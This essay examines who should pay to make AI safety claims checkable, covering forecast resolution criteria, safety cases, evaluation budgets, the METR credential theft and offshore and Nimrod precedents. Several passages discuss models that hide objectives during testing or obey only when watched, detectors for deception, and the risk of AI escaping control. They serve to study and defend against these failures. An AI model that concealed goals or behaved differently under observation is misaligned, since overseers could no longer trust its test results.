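# Who Should Pay the Cost of Making AI Safety Claims Checkable

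## What makes a safety claim checkable

Developers of advanced AI models make public statements about how safe those models are. Critics warn of the harm the models could do, and forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Governments, customers and investors act on these statements, often long before anyone can tell who was right. To find out, someone has to specify what a statement means, gather evidence, open the system to inspection and rule on the result. This takes money and time, and it can embarrass whoever made the statement. People who agree that the work should happen still disagree about who should pay for it: developers, critics, taxpayers, an industry fund, or the organisations that fund forecasting.

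A claim is checkable if its wording would let people who disagree about it now agree later on whether it proved true. Many statements about AI do not start out that way. "Advances in AI could lead to very bad outcomes" is a typical risk claim (a statement that an AI system could cause, or will not cause, a given harm). *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, rates a similarly worded question 3 out of 10, because "could" might mean a chance of one in ten, one in a thousand, or merely that somebody can imagine it happening.

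Developers' safety claims often depend on an adjective. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". The nonprofit evaluator METR examined that claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, tend to sound more exact. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months.

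### Rewriting a forecast

Amodei's forecast included a number and a date, yet people still could not agree on whether it came true. The technology news site The Information took it to cover all code and, six months later, asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it. The chatbot gave it an F. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumed that he meant only Anthropic and still found the prediction probably false. A year after the forecast, *Claim Chowder* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his only error was being too facile.

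The claim first lacks a clearly defined event, because it leaves open whose code is meant and what counts as writing it. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code. If every useful scrap counts, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share is closer to 90 percent. The choice of what to count could therefore decide the result. Plainer events have the same problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the question of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these come months apart.

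The 90 percent threshold is ambiguous unless the claim says what the figure is averaged over. When pressed in the same interview, Amodei said the figure held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research thought those teams were a minority. Adding "averaged over the whole company" would prevent anyone from defending the claim with results from only some teams.

A checkable forecast also needs a fixed month for the measurement. The forecast gave a window of "three to six months", Amodei declared success after about seven, and Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of it to come true after nine to fifteen. With a fixed month, everyone can see whether a forecast came true late and by how much.

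Naming a source of evidence in advance prevents a dispute over whose numbers to trust. Redwood Research had to rely on interviews, an employee's remark at a conference and private conversations. It said it would believe a figure in a system card, the technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model, if the company explained how it had counted. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the large forecasting platform Metaculus also asks for a fallback in case the chosen source becomes unavailable. A fallback matters a good deal here because only Anthropic can count its own code.

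A checkable claim also needs someone to rule on whether it came true. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a bet made in 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat at a menu price below $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter. By that stage in a bet, each side knows which reading would help it win. Metaculus avoids this problem by having its own administrators make every ruling, rather than the people who write the questions.

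The last thing to add is a probability, because without one, a forecaster whose prediction fails can say they only called the event likely. Redwood Research took the middle of Amodei's window, four and a half months, as his median, and inferred that he gave the event about a 65 percent chance of happening within six months. It estimated that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit. A forecaster leads by one bit when they gave twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei gave a 35 percent chance that the event would not happen within six months, a rival who gave that outcome 70 percent would be one bit ahead, since log₂(0.70/0.35) = 1.

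Put together, the forecast might read as follows. The additions are illustrative, and none of them is Amodei's.

> There is a 65 percent probability that AI models will write at least 90 percent of the lines Anthropic merges into its shared code in September 2025, averaged across the company and excluding synthetic data and one-off scripts. Anthropic will publish the figure and explain how it counted the lines in its next system card. An outside evaluator, named today, will judge the forecast and, if no figure appears by the end of the year, will estimate it from the records Anthropic is willing to show.

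Everything after the first sentence, except the probability, is part of the resolution criteria. Forecasters use this term for the written rules that specify what evidence settles a forecast or bet, on what date, and who decides.

### The clairvoyance test

A quick way to find the gaps in a claim is to check whether someone who sees the future could say if it came true, without first asking what it means. The test comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who knows every event and every measurable quantity but has no judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, made it popular among forecasters. Metaculus gives the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which does poorly on this test because the clairvoyant could see everything the AI ever does and still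 have to ask what counts as a goal.

Making a claim checkable can make it less relevant to decisions. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a tradeoff between rigor and relevance, in which the questions that can be settled cleanly tend to be about smaller things than decision-makers care about. The rewritten code forecast illustrates this. Redwood Research doubted that the share of code written by AI is a good indicator of automation, and guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of the code.

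Tetlock's remedy is to ask clusters of small questions that bear on one large one. Each camp in a dispute estimates how likely each small event would be if its own view were right and how likely if the other side's were, so every answer slightly favors one view. Ideally, each camp also says beforehand how much an unfavorable result would change its view. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate events might not establish the large conclusion. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that they change its odds. That seems right, though the camps can still disagree about how much each event should count.

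Safety claims pose a different problem for the test. Even if the clairvoyant knew that no catastrophe ever followed from Claude Opus 4.6, that would not settle whether the risk was "very low", because the outcome is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in five. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from the words alone how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

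Precise wording alone can't make every safety claim checkable. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* defines "very bad outcomes" as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within any five years before 2100. A clairvoyant could say at once whether this will happen, but everyone else would have to wait too long for the answer to be useful. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes a question about the risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover from a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. The list marks this question as possibly unresolvable and suggests that even a panel of judges would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. People have to check the reasoning behind such claims in advance, because waiting to see whether the event happens would be useless or dangerous.

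### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries have a format for that. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced it formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives (what must hold for the system to be safe enough), arguments that the objectives hold, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all this applies. A miniature version, adapted from their sketch, fits in three lines:

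> The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. This applies while the model is open to anyone with a free account, and until upgrades exceed a stated limit. The argument is that the model lacks every capability that experts think such an event would require, so it could not cause one even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results for each capability, a report from outside testers who tried to draw the capabilities out, and an estimate of how far later upgrades could raise them.

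An outsider can now challenge a specific claim, for example by arguing that the experts left out a capability or that the testers gave up too early. The figure of one in ten million rests almost entirely on the argument, since no track record could support it. After *n* years without such an event, the usual statistical upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*, so a track record would need to cover about thirty million years without one. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

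More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case along with the system, and it shapes the design. Writing the case for a finished model risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document only formalizes a decision already made.

Some safety claims are hard to check however well they are written. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias. They cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model without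 one. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion of "very low", but that does not make the conclusion false.

### Five costs

Defining a claim's terms mostly takes thinking time, and the work is easy to underestimate. For example, *AI safety forecasting questions* defines the share of labour AI has automated by comparing all the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours they would need later to produce the same outputs or close substitutes. A note specifies that a restaurant's ordering screen counts as replacing a waiter, even if the waiter was more attentive.

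Once the terms are settled, somebody has to produce the evidence, which for the labour question could take a small research project. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what is needed to check typical developer claims. Checking that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a test requires the prompts, the graders' instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version.

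Developers usually hold back some of this, and giving access to it adds the cost of staff time and the risk that trade secrets or instructions for weapons will leak. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of access, with public release where that is safe and confidential review where it is not. Where even confidential review is impossible, the developer could make only a weaker claim, which could not justify releasing a model. Deeper access can produce better evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Under current rules, outside evaluators do not get the access they need to run these detectors.

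Judging a claim can take very little work or a great deal. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to settle. METR (2026) read non-public material for its review of Anthropic's report and published both an original and an updated version. Judgments also become outdated when the system changes, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attaches a validity period to each finding.

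The fifth cost is the risk of being shown wrong. Tetlock observed that a famous pundit who enters a forecasting tournament can at best keep their reputation, because fans already expect them to win. Redwood Research worried that its scrutiny of Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who made them. A funder can pay for definitions, tests and judges, but whoever made the claim still faces the embarrassment if it is wrong.

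### Work, payment and burden of proof

Arguments about these costs often confuse three questions: who does the work, who pays for it, and who loses if the evidence is insufficient. The third question is about the burden of proof. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution carries that burden, but the taxpayer often pays for both sides' lawyers. Safety cases put the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues have reviewers presume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, but this doesn't settle whether the developer, the state or someone else pays the people who run the tests.

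The same thin evidence can count against different sides in different decisions. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported that the capability levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When it could not tell whether a model had crossed one, it added the safeguards anyway. By its own account, though, the same doubt made a weak case for action across the industry, which counted against those who wanted other companies to act.

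Each party has reasons to want precision and reasons to fear it. Developers can give outsiders grounds to believe a precise safety claim, but they can't decide afterwards what they meant. Critics can make a warning harder to dismiss by being precise, but if they name a date and the harm comes a year later, they will have been wrong in public. Regulators can enforce a precise claim more easily, but will find it harder to disown if a model meets the stated threshold and then hurts people. Forecasters need precision to earn a track record, which means spending much of their time on questions smaller than the ones their readers care about.

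## What the work costs and who pays now

Testing a single risk claim thoroughly can cost about $2 million. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through harmless versions of the tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A member of the team put the cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for every hour someone spent in the laboratory.

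The trial's funding came from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the money may therefore have come indirectly from the companies whose models the trial tested.

The trial gave less certainty than the team had planned for. They expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the AI group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6 to roughly 12 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a 90 percent chance of detecting that rise would take about 440 people in each group,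 nearly six times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues did get a useful upper bound by pooling all the tasks. They could probably rule out that AI made success on a typical task more than 2.6 times as likely.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can be cheaper. The post for METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with expert virologists, cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more broadly, cost $2.9 million. The post calls the trial's cost "comparable" to these, but the virology test cost only about a fifth as much as the trial. Its argument about how long the results stay useful is stronger. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but a benchmark helps to rule out danger only while models do worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions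 in their own specialties.

A trial also goes out of date, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The post proposes a new trial covering several models about every six months, because most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is easy. At the first trial's price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. The proposal assumes that a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, which isn't true of a model that anyone can download and keep.

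Settling a forecast costs almost nothing once someone has paid for the evidence. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, and the institute asked experts and forecasters with strong track records to predict the trial's results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true share. Checking that prediction means reading one number, which fits easily within the fifteen minutes Metaculus normally allows for settling a question. Producing that number required a laboratory, which three funders paid for.

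Prices for other kinds of work appear in various funders' lists and evaluators' announcements. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, itemizes its larger grants, many of which come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In its *Updates*, METR reports some of the labour involved in testing the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents.

| Work | Amount | Who paid | Source |
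|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial of AI help in a biology laboratory | $1.9 million | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | METR; Hong and colleagues |
| Virology benchmark with a comparison to human experts | $0.4 million (estimate) | Not stated | METR |
| Broader biology benchmark (LAB-Bench) | $2.9 million | Not stated | METR |
| Improvements to an existing mathematics benchmark (FrontierMath) | $70,000 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
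| Public tracker of AI data centers | $2.74 million | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| Computing budget for a measurement nonprofit | $600,000 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI |
| Looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring | Three weeks of one person's time | METR, from donations | METR |
| Ruling on a forecasting question | Normally up to 15 minutes of staff time | Metaculus | Metaculus |

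### Free credits

Developers often give evaluators the computing they need to run tests, and a theft in March 2026 showed how much this can be worth. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys, a credential that lets software use a model and charges the usage to an account. They found it in an app that a researcher had built with AI help and put online, where a flaw had silently disabled the login. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000, METR (2026) disclosed in August. A developer that METR did not name had granted the credits for free.

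Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss. The developer may have spent much less on serving the requests, but an evaluator without free credits would have to pay roughly the commercial price. In three weeks, the thieves used credits worth as much as Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for its computing budget in July 2026.

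The thieves were using about $200,000 of credits a week, and METR gave several reasons why nobody noticed. Staff were accustomed to evaluations that use huge amounts of computing and set off spurious error messages, and the internal dashboard left out some of the relevant data. Because METR wasn't paying, it also had no natural ceiling on spending and no way to set a limit on that key. The theft doesn't show how much METR normally uses, but it suggests that normal use was large enough for an extra $200,000 a week to go unnoticed.

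Other gifts are smaller or have no published value. OpenAI donated access to its products to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, which values the gift at $120,000 on its *Financial Transparency* page. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the biology trial, participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, presumably by arrangement with the developers.

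METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" (developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text). It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once listed both those donations and the free model access as examples of its conflicting incentives. METR would find the access much harder to replace than the donations. Another donor could make up for lost money, and could even buy credits for public models, but only the developer can provide a model it hasn't released.

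### The evaluators' budgets

Philanthropy pays for much of the independent work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million of the $50 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch's list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and fees from clients, but Epoch would struggle to replace this funding if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

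Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million. The budget would fall by 9 percent and then stay flat, so inflation will reduce its value while the models the institute has to test keep improving. In dollars, one year of this budget is roughly comparable to METR's $71 million, although METR's donors may have made commitments that cover several years.

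Public money also reaches the nonprofits, so their funding is not purely philanthropic. The UK institute is one of METR's donors. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for advanced models, has a contract with METR for technical assistance and has consulted Epoch.

Evaluators say all this is too little. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. According to the statement, they are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the assessments companies and governments request.

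More money might not fix this quickly. The post for METR on the biology trial argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run complicated operations, and that cost matters less. The first trial took four people more than a year. But Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's hiring, particularly because of the "skyrocketing" pay that AI companies were offering. These accounts can both be true if evaluators and developers are competing for the same people. In that case, developers' hiring raises the cost of checking their claims.

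### Costs without an invoice

Some of the most valuable work is never billed. Hong and colleagues thank 15 named employees of six AI companies for helping with the trial's design and operations. They also thank a ten-member advisory board, a three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count in a secondary analysis, and staff at several research organisations. The published cost is a single total, so outsiders can't tell how much of this time it covers. If most of these people gave their time for free, a group without the same contacts would have to pay more than $1.9 million to repeat the work.

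Deeper inspections take more of developers' time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The people who can explain how a model was trained are probably busy training the next one. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. If he is right, the cost of a full audit grows with the size and variety of the developer's staff.

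Evaluators have to spend their own money on security before they can safely accept access. After the theft and a second attack in May, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from an outside security firm. It also paid a reward to a researcher who found a flaw that exposed unpublished data. The May attackers appeared to want money and may have sought access to frontier models. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so these costs will probably rise as evaluators get more access.

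Customers sometimes have to bargain for the right to test an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review". The school had experts in contracts and AI governance, and it got the restriction removed at the last minute. A smaller customer might not have read the clause or had the leverage to change it. US federal agencies have more protection, because under government purchasing rules they should avoid contracts that prevent them from testing the AI they buy.

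### Who bears the five costs today

Whoever runs the test usually pays to define the terms. In the biology trial, the team had to decide what counted as success at each task and correct those definitions when they proved unrealistic. On the second day, it lowered the accuracy participants needed before moving on, because so few were reaching it. After the sessions ended, but before the team learned who had been in which group, it cut the threshold for producing a virus to a fifth of the original level. Grants paid for this work. Outsiders often pay even when a developer made the original claim, as when Redwood Research worked out what Amodei's forecast about code could mean.

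Donors and taxpayers pay most of the wages and laboratory costs of the outside evaluators who produce the evidence, while developers supply models and computing. Developers also buy some measurement directly. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI, which has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch lists these clients but not their fees. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its partners. METR refuses company money, so its donors subsidize developers by paying for work that a developer would otherwise have to buy or do without.

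To give evaluators access, developers provide desks and staff time and risk leaks, while evaluators pay for security. Developers can reduce their risk by withholding information, but readers then have less evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

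Donors also pay for most of the outside judging. Between March and November 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. METR's donors paid the reviewers, though Anthropic presumably spent staff time on the reviews and risked public criticism of its claims. Metaculus pays the administrators who settle its questions.

Being shown wrong mainly hurts whoever made the claim, though some people can limit the damage better than others. The paper on the biology trial reports its own mistaken assumptions about success rates next to the results. A developer that gives outsiders access can negotiate what they will be allowed to say. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, and METR may disclose whether its conclusions depend on redacted material. But readers still can't check whether a redaction hides a trade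 secret or an embarrassing finding.

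## The case for making developers pay

Donors and taxpayers now pay most of the outsiders who check developers' claims. Many people think developers should pay instead. Developers choose to build the models and collect the revenue, they know more about the models than anyone else, and they can decide not to release one. Other industries already work this way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive charges companies for some of its inspectors' time so that, as HSE (2026) puts it, "those creating risks are paying for the regulation of that risk".

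These reasons support different parts of the conclusion. Developers create the risk and profit from it, which is a reason to charge them. Their knowledge is a reason to have them do the work, though a government could still pay for it. Their power to stop is a reason to put the burden of proof on them, because if the evidence is too thin to settle whether a model is safe, they can wait and gather more, while the people it might harm don't have that option.

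Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument from knowledge. Regulators who write specific safety rules have to work out which precautions are adequate, with less information and expertise than the companies they regulate. Forcing companies to share information only partly helps, because some of what engineers know is hard to convey. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a company that can afford to build one can probably afford to comply. A developer that already manages its risks as well as it has promised should have little more to pay for than documentation.

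Moving the burden of proof to developers would also change their incentives. At present, evaluators often have to find signs of danger, and if they find none, the developer releases the model. The developer therefore benefits when an evaluator runs out of time or money, since a weak test finds less. If release depended on convincing evidence of safety, a weak test would hurt the developer's case, and the developer would have a reason to pay for a better one. This is probably the best argument for moving the burden, because it works even if developers care only about revenue. It assumes that whoever reviews the evidence can tell a good test from one that merely looks good.

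### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a procedure for putting the argument into practice. A regulator lists the kinds of harm it wants to prevent and sets a maximum acceptable risk for each. The developer of a high-risk model must then show that its activities keep every risk below the limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. One precedent is nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

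The developer could draw its evidence from the model's behavior, its internal workings and the way it was trained. For internal workings, the paper describes a test with perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. The testers have trained an unknown number of them to follow instructions only when someone seems to be paying attention. The developer passes if its tools pick out the deceptive models from their internals alone. Passing would help address hidden objectives, which behavioral tests can't rule out. The developer would also have to document its security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

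The list doesn't give a period for its limits, so they need more work before anyone could apply them. If 1 in 100,000 is the limit for a single year, and ten developers are each just below it, their combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If it is the limit for a model's lifetime, the combined risk depends on how many models they release. A regulator would have to choose the period, so taxpayers would still pay for some of the work of defining terms even if developers paid for all the evidence.

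### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Nobody knows how to show that a very advanced model is safe to this standard, so some critics regard the requirement as a ban on advanced AI. *Affirmative safety* gave them some support in 2024 by acknowledging that research on models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare.

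Buhl and colleagues accepted part of the objection. They thought developers could already make a reasonable argument that a model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they expected this argument to fail as models improved. A developer would then have to show that its controls work, or that the model can be trusted with its abilities, and nobody had well-established methods for either. They concluded that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until someone can make an adequate case that they are safe.

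The critics are right that the rule could stop releases of the most capable models, perhaps for years. People who think these models could kill millions of people will see this as the purpose of the rule, while those who think the danger is remote will see years of lost benefits. Nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence that would settle their disagreement.

A softer rule might require evidence of safety rather than proof. But a developer could then comply by reporting that it had spent a certain amount trying to make the model misbehave and had found nothing. This is close to the present arrangement, except that the developer pays. Narrowing the claim seems more promising. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could write safety cases for specific applications when they can't justify a general release. A company might be unable to show that a model is safe for anyone with an account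 to use, but able to show that a hospital can safely use it to summarize patients' notes.

A strict rule in one country could also hold back a careful developer while a less careful one elsewhere gets ahead. This is a serious problem for a country acting alone, but any rule that delays releases would create it, whoever pays for the evidence.

Drug regulation is a familiar precedent for making companies show that a product is safe before they sell it, but critics say it also shows how such a requirement can delay good products. A regulator that approves a harmful drug faces a scandal, while the patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Britain authorized Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine nine days before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did. The FDA also faces criticism for approving drugs too readily, as when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 against the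 advice of its outside experts.

AI seems closer to medicine than to aviation, though aviation might be a more popular example to follow. Few people complain that airliners are too safe, since too much caution there mostly costs money. Holding back an AI model could also hold back treatments or discoveries it would have helped with. That is a good reason to consider the harm from delay when setting the limits, and to require a full case only for the riskiest systems. It has little bearing on who should pay, since a regulator can be too cautious whether companies or taxpayers fund the tests.

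### Safety cases for oil platforms

Britain's offshore oil industry has worked under a similar rule for decades. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, recommended that every operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. Other industries were also moving toward safety cases. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents had led people to doubt that detailed design rules made companies think about the safety of whole systems.

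Under the current rules, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator may not run a production platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must normally submit the case at least six months in advance. It has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and arranged suitable measures to control the risks. If the regulator does not accept the case, the operator bears the cost of keeping the platform idle.

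Much of the work happens before the platform exists. The operator has to notify the regulator of the design early enough to take account of the regulator's comments. Before finishing the design, the operator must also set up a scheme under which an independent verifier examines the equipment that could cause or is meant to prevent a major accident. Verifiers can't examine anything they have been responsible for. The operator has to record any reservations a verifier has about the scheme.

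Operators also pay for the regulator's time. According to HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024), the bill covers everything its inspectors do to assess a case, from planning to asking for more information. The hourly rate, which rose from £322 to £332 in April 2026, includes industry-specific research and a share of HSE's overheads. Applying the new rate to HSE's examples of past reviews gives a rough estimate of the cost.

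| Installation | Review time | Cost at £332 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gas platform, normally unattended | 133 hours | £44,000 |
| Deep-water drilling unit | 281 hours | £93,000 |
| Oil production platform linked to living quarters | 629 hours | £209,000 |
| Floating oil and gas production unit | 814 hours | £270,000 |
| Floating production and storage vessel of a novel design | 1,110 hours | £369,000 |

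HSE notes that the time depends on the quality of the case, so an operator that submits a muddled one pays more. Operators also pay for inspections, and an installation may have up to two a year. A typical team of three inspectors spends about 30 working days on each, at a cost of roughly £74,000. Operators are also charged for accident investigations and for serving enforcement notices, even if they later overturn the notice on appeal.

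The largest bill in the table is far smaller than the $1.9 million that Active Site's biology trial cost. But that bill covers only HSE's review, and the operator also has to pay its own staff, consultants and verifier to produce the case. Similar fees for AI could help a regulator hire experts. Buhl and colleagues consider hiring them essential, and it may require salaries above the usual public rates. AI reviewers would have a harder job than HSE's inspectors, who know a great deal about what causes fires on oil platforms. The AI reviewers would also have to keep up with models that change every few months.

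It is uncertain how many accidents safety cases prevent. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Good evidence would be hard to collect because disasters are rare.

### The Nimrod safety case

A company that writes its own safety case may use it to justify what it already wanted to do. The best-known British example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that produced the Nimrod Review, traced the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*).

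The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to write, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the conclusion that a properly written case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave also found problems in many of the defence ministry's other safety cases.

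The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a matter of paperwork. That record was also too short to support the assumption. Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would, by the usual 3/*n* bound, rule out only a rate of more than about one fire every ten years across the whole fleet.

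According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems and the ministry's own Nimrod team wrote the safety case, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry had contracted the work out to BAE Systems and simply accepted that it was complete. So the public paid for the safety case, and the ministry that accepted it also needed the aircraft to fly.

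Making BAE Systems pay would not have fixed this. The offshore rules offer better protection because the regulator has no platform of its own to keep running and can reject a safety case. A developer whose own staff write and review its safety case, and whose own executives approve it, is closer to the ministry's position. Buhl and colleagues recommend separating these roles within the company, but note that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and experience with the models.

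Another safeguard they mention is for a third party to write a "risk case", which sets out why the system might be unsafe, so that the regulator can read both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the people who designed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history doesn't show that an opposing case would fail for AI, where far less is known about the hazards. But someone would have to pay the third party, which might be less critical if it depended on the developer's money.

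### What the law requires of AI developers

Recent laws in Europe and the United States require AI developers to do some of what oil operators do. None of them requires a regulator to accept the developer's safety case before a release.

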